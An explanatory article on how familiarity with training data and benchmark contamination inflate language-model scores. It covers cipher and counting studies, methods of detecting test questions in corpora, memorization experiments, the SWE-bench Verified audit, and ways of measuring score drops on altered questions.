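Word-frequency lists are another substitute. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) scored a sentence by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies. They had a language model rewrite GSM8K questions in more common and less common words, and kept 738 pairs that three people agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 got 71.5% right in the common wording and 63.6% in the rare wording. The arithmetic was the same, but rare words may also make a question harder to understand. The score also ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "Man the bit dog the" count as equally familiar.

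The probability that a smaller public model assigns to a sentence takes word order into account. But that model was trained on a different and often older corpus, so a phrase that became common after the corpus was collected will look rare.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Rare questions are often harder, so better counts of how often questions appear in training data would not by themselves separate familiarity from difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by pairing tasks that take nearly the same steps but differ in how often they appear in text. It argues that training on next-word prediction (autoregression) continues to influence a model even on tasks that seem unrelated to it.

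One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet and continues from A after Z. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, because people often use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints online. "Well" becomes "Jryy" with a shift of 13 and "Iqxx" with a shift of 12. To decode either, one subtracts the shift from each letter's position in the alphabet and adds 26 if the result is below 1.

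GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13. When the shift was 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," although decoding either cipher takes one subtraction per letter.

McCoy and colleagues built seven pairs and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always telling the model which version to use. These are GPT-4's results on five of the pairs, with a shift of 2 as the rare cipher:

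| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decode a shift cipher** | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| **Write in Pig Latin** | Move each word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay" | Add "uv" instead | 39% | 13% |
| **Form an acronym** | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| **Apply a formula** | (9/5)*x* + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 33% | 0% |
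| **Sort words** | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

The other two pairs, writing in a shift cipher and decoding Pig Latin, also favoured the common version.

The pairs are not perfectly matched. Because 13 is half of 26, a shift of 13 gives the same result forwards and backwards, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. But GPT-4 also scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which don't have this advantage. It scored below 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. A shift of 1 is the natural first example of a cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so both appear often in text. Difficulty can't easily explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with either of them.

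Sorting in reverse might also take an extra step. As a check, GPT-4 sorted numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often, and scored 82% and 80% respectively. Reversing an order therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly when both orders are common. The inputs to the two formulas were also chosen to produce the same set of answers, and GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one.

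GPT-4 did better on ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's corpus has a different mix of documents, which would matter because 13 appears most often in forums, while 1 and 3 appear most often in explanations of ciphers. A model may also learn more from an explanation that spells out the steps than from a forum post that only uses the cipher, but a simple count gives both the same weight.

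*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 decoded some rare cipher shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but it still did noticeably better at a shift of 13 than at nearby shifts. The paper claims only that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that the models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its cipher scores considerably, but it still scored higher on common shifts than on rare ones.

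### Likely and unlikely answers

A coded message has only one correct reading, so how likely that reading is as a piece of English should not matter. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would, using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible reading. P(input | output) measures how well the reading fits the code, and P(output) is how likely the reading is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong reading has a fit of zero, so how likely it is as text doesn't matter. If the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, some wrong readings have a small positive fit, and one that is very likely as text can score higher than the correct reading.

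In one test, the correct decoding included "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chanted" fits the encoded text 10 times as well but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Overall, "changed" is then 5 times as likely as "chanted".

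GPT-4 decoded 51% of encoded news sentences, but only 13% when some words were replaced with unlikely ones and the words were then shuffled, although the rule for each letter was the same. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in counting. GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. The longer list takes slightly more work to count, but 30 is a more common number.

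### Reasoning models and ceiling effects

GPT-4 answered most of these questions without writing any steps. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers still rose with the likelihood of the answer, from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But it scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones.

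Such high scores could hide an effect of how common a task is, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists to sort in which every word began with *i*, so it had to compare later letters, and coded messages that decoded to improbable text. On both tasks, o1 did better on the common version than on the rare one.

The model also wrote far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was nearly equal. Token counts were similar for the other three pairs. Token counts can show differences that accuracy misses because they aren't capped at 100%.

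A ceiling effect can hide the effect of unfamiliarity in a strong model. Suppose that *a* = 1 in the item response formula and that unfamiliarity has the same effect as making a question one unit harder. A model whose ability equals the question's original difficulty drops from 50% to 27%. The same increase in difficulty lowers the score of a model five units above it only from 99.3% to 98.2%. That is about one question in a hundred, which a test with 100 questions per version would probably miss. Very low scores can also hide the effect of unfamiliarity, through a floor effect. GPT-3.5 could hardly encode messages with any shift, so it showed no reliable difference between common and rare shifts.

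### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In later tests, models did much better at rare ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found that GPT-4o decoded ordinary English words 100% of the time with the common shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. On nonsense words, the scores were 28%, 40% and 32%. With only 25 texts in each group, the differences between the nonsense scores are small, but the common shift no longer had a clear advantage. GPT-4o's perfect score therefore seems to have depended on both a common shift and a likely answer.

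Nonsense also caused trouble for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which repeatedly wrote that its decoded text must be wrong because it wasn't English, and often reached its token limit without giving a final answer. This check would be useful with ordinary messages, where a nonsense result usually does mean a mistake. *CipherBank* (2025) also found that models generally decoded text better when it followed recognizable patterns, and attributed this to models relying on plausible wording instead of strictly applying the cipher's rules.

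Other ciphers are less closely matched. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is less common than shift ciphers. Models did badly on the Bacon cipher, which is also rare. But it replaces each letter with a group of five, and the coded text took 7.9 times as many tokens as the original, so length may have caused some of the failures.

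*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts on common seven-letter strings. Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2% right, GPT-4o got 79.5%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting got 98.4%, with 10 errors in 625 attempts. Even if all 10 errors were on shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, o3-mini got 98.2% right on those rarer shifts, where GPT-4 had scored below 3% on longer messages. o3-mini therefore did not show the large gap between common and rare shifts, but 10 errors are too few to rule out a small one, and the test included no unlikely strings.

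When a model's score is at the ceiling, the test can't measure the effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested whether reasoning improves letter counting. Across six models, accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Two Claude models got all 500 answers right with and without reasoning, so the study reports the effect as untestable for them, not as absent.

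A better solution is to make the task harder until the model fails. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did this with counting. Apart from a few isolated slips, Claude Fable 5 gave exact counts up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. The lists in the original *Embers* study stopped at 100 items, too short to reveal this limit. Another leading model could count up to 89 items separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Comma-separated lists are much more common in text, so familiarity is a plausible cause, though the two symbols may also split into tokens differently.

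## Test questions in the training data

To find out how much contamination affects a benchmark score, researchers must check whether the test questions were in the training corpus and, separately, whether their presence changed the model's answers.

### Searching an open corpus

The simplest search looks for matching runs of words. The filter for GPT-3, for example, used runs of 13 words. The question about the baker's rolls in the previous section has 18 words, so it contains six such runs, and an exact copy on a web page would match all of them. A copy with "buns" in place of the first "rolls" would match none, because all six runs include that word, the ninth in the question. Shorter runs would catch this copy, but they would also flag many texts that only share a common phrase.

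Developers have long known that string matching can miss reworded test questions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers used it to search their training data for problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and remove them. They acknowledged that it couldn't reliably find reworded versions posted online.

A newer kind of search tolerates small changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and allows a match to replace, add or drop words. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in about 0.3 seconds, and Yoneda and colleagues report that it finds contamination that earlier tools miss. Because it still follows word order, it should catch "buns" for "rolls" but could miss a question that someone has rewritten from scratch.

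Embedding search can find reworded versions of a test question in the training data. A program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and compares vectors by their cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction. Two passages can score high even if they share few words. They can also score high just because they share a topic, so someone still has to judge whether a match is equivalent to the test question.

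Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a model with published training data. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, so a more general problem also counted. They embedded 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each programming question, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of passages, up to 100 from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a second rechecked those it accepted.

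They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. None of the filters that developers normally use caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs, and all of them together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and the first judge missed some true duplicates. But in a check against human labels, that judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate MBPP pairs. At an error rate of 5%, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99% of the time. The second judge was meant to remove such matches. A stronger reason to trust the MBPP result is that the closest passage alone was a duplicate for about 90%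 of the problems. For CodeForces, that figure was only 28.4%, so its 75.9% depends much more on the deeper search.

### Easier problems had more duplicates

Easier CodeForces problems were more likely than harder ones to have a semantic duplicate in the corpus. Difficulty and familiarity are therefore correlated in real training data, which is consistent with GPT-4o's ratings of published benchmarks. Either one could explain why a model does worse on the hard CodeForces problems. They are probably correlated because people are more likely to independently write the same simple exercise than the same hard one.

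Harder problems can also be more exposed than easier ones. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of these puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Larger puzzles were more exposed, with a share of 70% or more among grids of four by four or larger. (The paper's appendix also gives 70% for the whole benchmark, but its count for the full set is 49.5%.) The Olmo team has since fixed the contamination.

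Even so, the copies seem to have had a modest effect. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage, a rise that Spiesberger and colleagues attribute to the copied puzzles. If the model had memorized the answers to half the test, its score would have risen far more than 4.5 points.

### Testing recall when the corpus is closed

Researchers without access to the training corpus look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. One test gives the model the first half of a benchmark question and asks for the rest. If the model reproduces details that nobody could guess, such as an odd name and three particular numbers, the question was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce them is only weak evidence that the question was absent, because the model may have learned from it without being able to recite it, or the corpus may have contained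 only a reworded copy.

Another test compares the probability a model gives to the benchmark's questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to 99 random shuffles. Benchmarks usually circulate as a file with the questions in a fixed but arbitrary order, so a model that never trained on the file should give that order a higher probability only by chance. If the order made no difference, the published one would rank first about once in 100 tries. This test can detect training on the whole file, but it will miss questions that reached the corpus one at a time, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

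Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The basic version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, since training on a text raises its probability. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, assuming that a text the model wasn't trained on will contain more tokens with very low probability. But a simple, predictable text gets a high probability whether or not the model was trained on it.

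Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much this matters. They paired documents by source, length and how well OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, already predicted them, then flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They repeated an official training stage of the model with the chosen documents added, and measured how often a test scored a document from the training data higher than one left out. Guessing would be right half the time, which gives a baseline of 0.5.

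The tests that used only the model itself scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on documents that the model saw once. Banaei and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly rank texts by how surprising they are. Many earlier evaluations compared texts from before a model's cutoff date with texts from after it. The two groups can differ in topic and style, so a test could do well without detecting exposure.

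Comparing the model with a second model trained the same way but without the added documents raised the score to 0.767, which still wasn't enough to identify individual documents. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

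Groups of documents are much easier to detect. Comparing the model with its twin gave an 80% chance of detecting that it had trained on one member of each matched pair, using only 13 pairs. Comparing it with the publicly released model from just before that training stage required 87 pairs for the same chance. Most benchmarks have more than 87 questions, but the method also requires matched questions that were certainly not in training, and a fully published benchmark has none.

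Without matched documents, a researcher could easily mistake familiarity with a kind of text for exposure to a particular document, because training on some documents also makes similar ones more probable. Training on research preprints raised the log probability of other preprints, which the model never saw, by 0.042 nats (natural-log units) per token. Preprints that were in the training data gained only another 0.023 nats per token.

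Test questions are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on corpora into which they had inserted test questions a known number of times. For questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the membership inference method Min-K%++ scored 0.58 after one copy, 0.73 after four and 0.94 after 16. Membership inference is therefore least useful for questions that appeared only once or twice, though even that may be enough to affect a model's answers.

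### Detection in reasoning models

Reasoning models create a further problem because they may have trained on a question together with a long worked solution, which an outside tester rarely has. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the questions in six benchmarks and tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish the two halves. Some methods partly could after the models had learned from worked solutions. They did less well after later reinforcement learning, although the models' scores stayed inflated. When the contaminated training came last, on models that could already reason well, most methods did little better than guessing.

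The most likely reason is that these models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. Most detectors rely on a difference between memorized and new questions, which was small here. A negative result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model was not trained on a benchmark.

### Presence and effect

A model can recite a solution without being able to use it. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design scientific instruments that use neutrons, also tests whether they can write out the reference solutions from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced one of the 16 scored solutions but failed the corresponding task in both test conditions.

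The standard way to define the effect of exposure is counterfactual memorization. Feldman and Zhang introduced the idea in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to language models. For an item *x*, it is:

mem(*x*) = E[accuracy on *x* when *x* was in training] − E[accuracy on *x* when *x* was not in training]

E is the average over many models, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Suppose models answer one question correctly 95% of the time if they trained on it and 90% if they didn't. Its counterfactual memorization is 5 points, and the question is easy for these models. If the figures for another question are 60% and 10%, its counterfactual memorization is 50 points, and most of the correct answers from models that trained on it come from having trained on it.

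The second term, accuracy without the question in the training data, shows how hard the question is for models that haven't trained on it. The formula therefore separates difficulty from memorization, which a benchmark score combines. The separation is incomplete because the rest of the corpus can still help the models. If a researcher removes a question but leaves a reworded copy, accuracy may stay at 90%, and the formula would show little memorization even though the models had practised an equivalent question.

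The measure also requires training many models. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used 400 trained models, which would be impractical to repeat with a large commercial model. The most memorized texts were generally unusual ones, such as passages in capital letters, tables and text in several languages.

### Inserting test questions at random

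An approach that takes less compute is to train one model and randomly choose which test questions go into its corpus. Random selection makes the inserted questions about as hard, on average, as the ones left out. The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the average effect of exposure, but not the effect on any single question.

Wei and colleagues inserted test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They first removed documents that already contained the questions, then inserted each question between 0 and 256 times. They also trained a standard version of each model without insertions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a question once raised accuracy on three benchmarks, which covered factual questions, everyday physical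 knowledge and choosing a likely ending to a passage.

The effect of a copy depended on the rest of the training. It was weaker in the larger corpus, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorized a text from fewer copies than the smaller model did. When the researchers inserted the copies only during the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed memorization. A researcher who finds a question in a corpus therefore can't infer from that alone how many points it added to the score.

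Exposure to test questions taught the models particular strings of text rather than how to solve the problems. Apart from small gains on two benchmarks, seeing some questions did not help with others from the same benchmark. It sometimes hurt on WinoGrande, which asks models to fill in a blank by working out whom or what a sentence refers to. WinoGrande questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, and models that had seen one question in a pair did worse on the other than on entirely new questions. The models also did worse when a question they had seen as multiple choice was presented as a fill-in-the-blank question, and their accuracy fell further when they had seen more copies of it.

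*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers lowered accuracy to the level of models that had never seen the test, regardless of the number of copies.

Researchers can also vary how strongly a model memorizes while keeping its exposure the same. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) inserted 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and adjusted the training objective to reward more confident predictions. As they increased this reward, accuracy on the inserted questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same. The gap between the two groups can therefore grow without a change in the model's ability to answer new questions.

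### Training on equivalent questions

In all of these experiments, exposure mostly helped with the questions a model had seen. Spiesberger and colleagues found that this is not always true, so comparing a model's scores on seen and unseen questions from the same benchmark can fail to measure contamination. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training questions.

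One benchmark was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from outlines of facts and deductions. Its semantic duplicates were new stories from the same outlines, some with changes to details that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, the researchers paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different programs that solved them.

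| Training data | Before training | Trained half | Held-out half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR, exact** | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| **MuSR, most altered stories** | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic, exact** | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| **ZebraLogic, paraphrased** | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| **MBPP, exact** | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
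| **MBPP, semantic** | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves. A researcher who compared only the halves would find no difference and might conclude that contamination had no effect. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the questions the model had seen, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves. Semantic duplicates helped little on ZebraLogic, and the version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many in the held-out half.

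Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They have weaker evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks than that they extend to new questions. The benchmark they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance, so a small improvement might not have shown. The one they paired with ZebraLogic contains science questions, not logic puzzles. The closest match was HumanEval, which tests writing short Python programs, as MBPP does. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

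The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate passages closest to each benchmark. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score, so a similar topic alone does not explain the gains. The comparison is weak for MuSR, however, because the corpus contained nothing much like its mysteries.

They then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Among the 0.1% of passages closest to an MBPP question, about 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. To match that rate, they put four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it. After ten passes through the data, the models' accuracy on the held-out questions was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on a clean version of the set.

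The rate of duplication is realistic for one question but less so for the whole benchmark, because all 125 questions had duplicates at once and murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The rate also came from simple Python exercises, while the searched data contained no duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the 11-point difference arose because the clean model got worse during training.

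It isn't clear why training on some questions helped so much with others here and so little in the pretraining experiments. Spiesberger and colleagues started with more capable models, trained them at a later stage and, in the experiments in the table, included worked solutions from a strong model. Any of these differences could have led the models to learn a method that works across a benchmark instead of memorizing answers.

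### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Some test questions are so badly specified that a model is more likely to pass by recalling the answer than by reasoning. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the changes it makes. Developers widely used the benchmark to report progress, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months.

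OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail by choosing another name.

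By these figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks are seriously flawed. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. This is only a rough ceiling, since o3 may have occasionally solved some of the flawed tasks and the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500 tasks.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, a Django task, required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it decided to include it. A solver without that memory would mostly have been guessing. The model's success on this task therefore reflects its knowledge of Django's later history much more than its reasoning ability.

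That knowledge may have come from outside the benchmark. The model's reasoning referred to Django's public release notes, which an experienced Django programmer might also know. But the task was set at a point before the change, so the notes revealed part of the answer.

OpenAI also tested recall directly by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI separately checked for cases in which it had revealed too much. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and the original fix, including the exact line numbers. These examples prove exposure to some tasks, but they don't show how much that exposure raised any model's score.

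OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated, from a similar audit, that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Not every pass on a broken task can be attributed to recall, because some of the tests accepted incomplete solutions.

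### Giving every model the same practice

Removing every copy of a test question from the training data would still leave models unequally prepared. One developer may include thousands of multiple-choice science questions in training because benchmarks use that format, while another includes none. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating but argue that it can make one model family look better than another when the two differ mainly in how much they practiced the task.

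Their remedy is to give the models the same extra training before testing them, which Hardt also recommends. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 55%, but after the same extra training they score 72% and 71%. Most of the original 15-point difference then probably came from A's earlier practice. If the scores after training were instead 75% and 60%, unequal practice would be a poor explanation for the difference.

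Training can raise accuracy substantially even when the data contains no test questions. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on the clean set, which contained no MuSR duplicates, raised the accuracy of two Qwen models on the held-out mysteries by about 8 points.

Giving both models the same extra training before the test can't undo contamination. If model A has memorized 50 test answers, it will still reproduce them afterwards, and the extra training data may itself contain semantic duplicates of the test questions. The method also removes a difference that matters to some users. A company that plans to use a model as released, on tasks nobody has prepared it for, needs to know how the model performs without the extra training.

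## Inferring familiarity from a drop in score

When researchers compare matched questions, the published question is the original and the altered, less familiar version is the variant. The variant gap is the score on the originals minus the score on the variants. A positive gap suggests that familiarity helped with the originals, but this conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The original and the variant demand the same work.
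2. The variant is less familiar to the model.
3. The score falls by more than chance would explain.
4. Nothing else changed, such as the clarity of the wording, the answer format or the way the text splits into tokens.

If all four are true, part of the score on the originals depended on familiarity. The gap does not measure the full benefit of training, because the model's practice with other word problems raises its scores on both the originals and the versions with new numbers.

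### Objections to the premises

A variant may take more work to solve than its original. Replacing 20 × 30 with 27 × 38 keeps the story of a word problem but adds several steps of arithmetic. Researchers can limit this by counting the steps in both solutions and rejecting variants that need more. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from 100 GSM8K problems, alters them in seven ways at five levels of intensity, and keeps a variant only if it passes a validity check. Such a check can confirm that the answer is still correct, but not that the variant is as hard as the original.

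A variant can also be easier than the original, which hides the effect of familiarity. In *EngiBench* (2025), a set of engineering problems, average model accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.5% after small changes to the wording or numbers. It rose to 89.4% when the researchers rewrote the problems as bare mathematics. The rewritten problems looked less like the originals, but models no longer had to interpret an engineering description.

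The variant may also be as familiar as the original. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, training Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR mysteries helped it about as much on the other half as on the half it had seen. If the training corpus is open, the most direct check is to search it for the variants. If the corpus is closed, researchers can write variants after the model's cutoff date, or build several increasingly rare sets and see whether the score falls at each step. Researchers who wrongly assume that a variant is less familiar will usually underestimate how much familiarity matters. They will overestimate it if they don't notice that the variant is also harder.

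Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 74 of their variants. The analyst can ignore every pair in which the model got both right or both wrong. If the model solved only the original in 8 pairs and only the variant in 2, ten flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. If the split were 6 to 0, the figure for six flips would be about 3%, although the score fell by 6 points in both cases. Mixed-effects models extend this comparison to tests with many variants of each question.

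Choosing the original questions by a model's results creates a false drop in its score. If researchers keep only the questions that the model answered correctly on one attempt, its score starts at 100% and will probably fall on a second attempt. Running the original questions again shows how much of the drop comes from this selection.

Small changes in wording can lower scores even when the problem stays the same. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random changes to the wording reduced accuracy in all seven models tested, by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 22.30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the drop for one small model could have been due to chance. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that heavy keyboard typos hurt performance more than the other two kinds of edit. Typos make text both less familiar and harder to read, so the drop has two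 possible causes.

One control is to use several natural rewordings instead of one. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, defines the difference for question *i* as:

*Dᵢ* = score on the original wording − average score over the rewordings

If the published wording does better than the average of ten clear rewordings, one badly written variant is unlikely to be the reason.

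Researchers can also apply the same alteration to questions that cannot have been in the model's training data. Suppose it lowers the score from 85% to 70% on published questions and from 78% to 72% on newly written ones. The model was not trained on the new questions' original wording, so their 6-point drop estimates the effect of the alteration itself. Familiarity may explain the other 9 points of the drop on published questions.

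### People as a control

Testing people on both the originals and the variants can show whether the variants are harder for solvers who did not learn from the model's training corpus. Suppose a model falls from 90% on the originals to 70% on the variants, while people fall from 90% to 84%. The model's score drops by 20 points, 14 more than the people's score.

This subtraction assumes that the added difficulty lowers the model's score and people's scores by the same amount. A long string of digits, for example, may strain a person's memory but not a model's. People may also know the originals, in which case part of their drop reflects familiarity and the subtraction removes too much. The best control group has practiced both versions equally or not at all. It also has to be large, because chance affects the human scores too. One trial gave disguised problems to 172 people for this purpose.

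The people and the models also have to answer the same questions. In *EngiBench*, human experts scored an average of 8.73 on the original open-ended problems in the test's third level and 8.74 on the altered versions, so the changes apparently made those problems no harder for them. The models' drop from 82.9% to 81.5% was on the first level, so the expert scores can't show whether the first-level variants were harder.

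### Percentage points and log-odds

The size of an excess also depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the item response formula, the log-odds equal *a*(*θ* − *b*). With *a* = 1, making a question one unit harder therefore lowers the log-odds by 1, whatever the starting score.

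| Change in score | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| **90% to 70%** | 20 | 1.35 |
| **90% to 84%** | 6 | 0.54 |
| **99% to 95%** | 4 | 1.65 |
| **60% to 50%** | 10 | 0.41 |

In the example with people, the model's excess is 1.35 − 0.54, or 0.81 in log-odds. The model lost more than the people did on both scales.

The scales can also give opposite results. A fall from 99% to 95% is smaller in points than a fall from 60% to 50%, but the first multiplies the number of errors by five, while the second increases it by a quarter. If a model had the first fall and people had the second, the model would have lost 6 fewer points than the people but 1.25 more in log-odds. An analyst could use the same four scores to argue either that the model relied on familiarity or that it did not.

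Comparing the model with people who scored the same on the originals avoids this disagreement, because whoever scores lower on the variants has then lost more in both points and log-odds. When the starting scores differ, the better scale depends on the question. The drop in points shows how many more tasks the model will fail, which matters to someone deploying it. Log-odds are better for estimating a change in difficulty or familiarity, if the item response formula fits.

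Log-odds are unstable near 0% and 100%, and infinite at 100%. On a 500-question test, a second error lowers the log-odds by about 0.7, nearly as much as the whole excess in the example.

### Three sets of chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used recorded chess games as a substitute for a secret training corpus and built three sets of 500 positions.

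Each known position appeared in at least 1,000 games in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. These positions come from standard openings, which books and websites discuss at length. For the random-play positions, a program made ten random legal moves for each side from the start of the game, and the researchers dropped any position already in the database. These boards still resemble openings, with most pieces present. For the scattered positions, a program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, then rejected arrangements that broke basic rules. Few of these boards could come from a real game.

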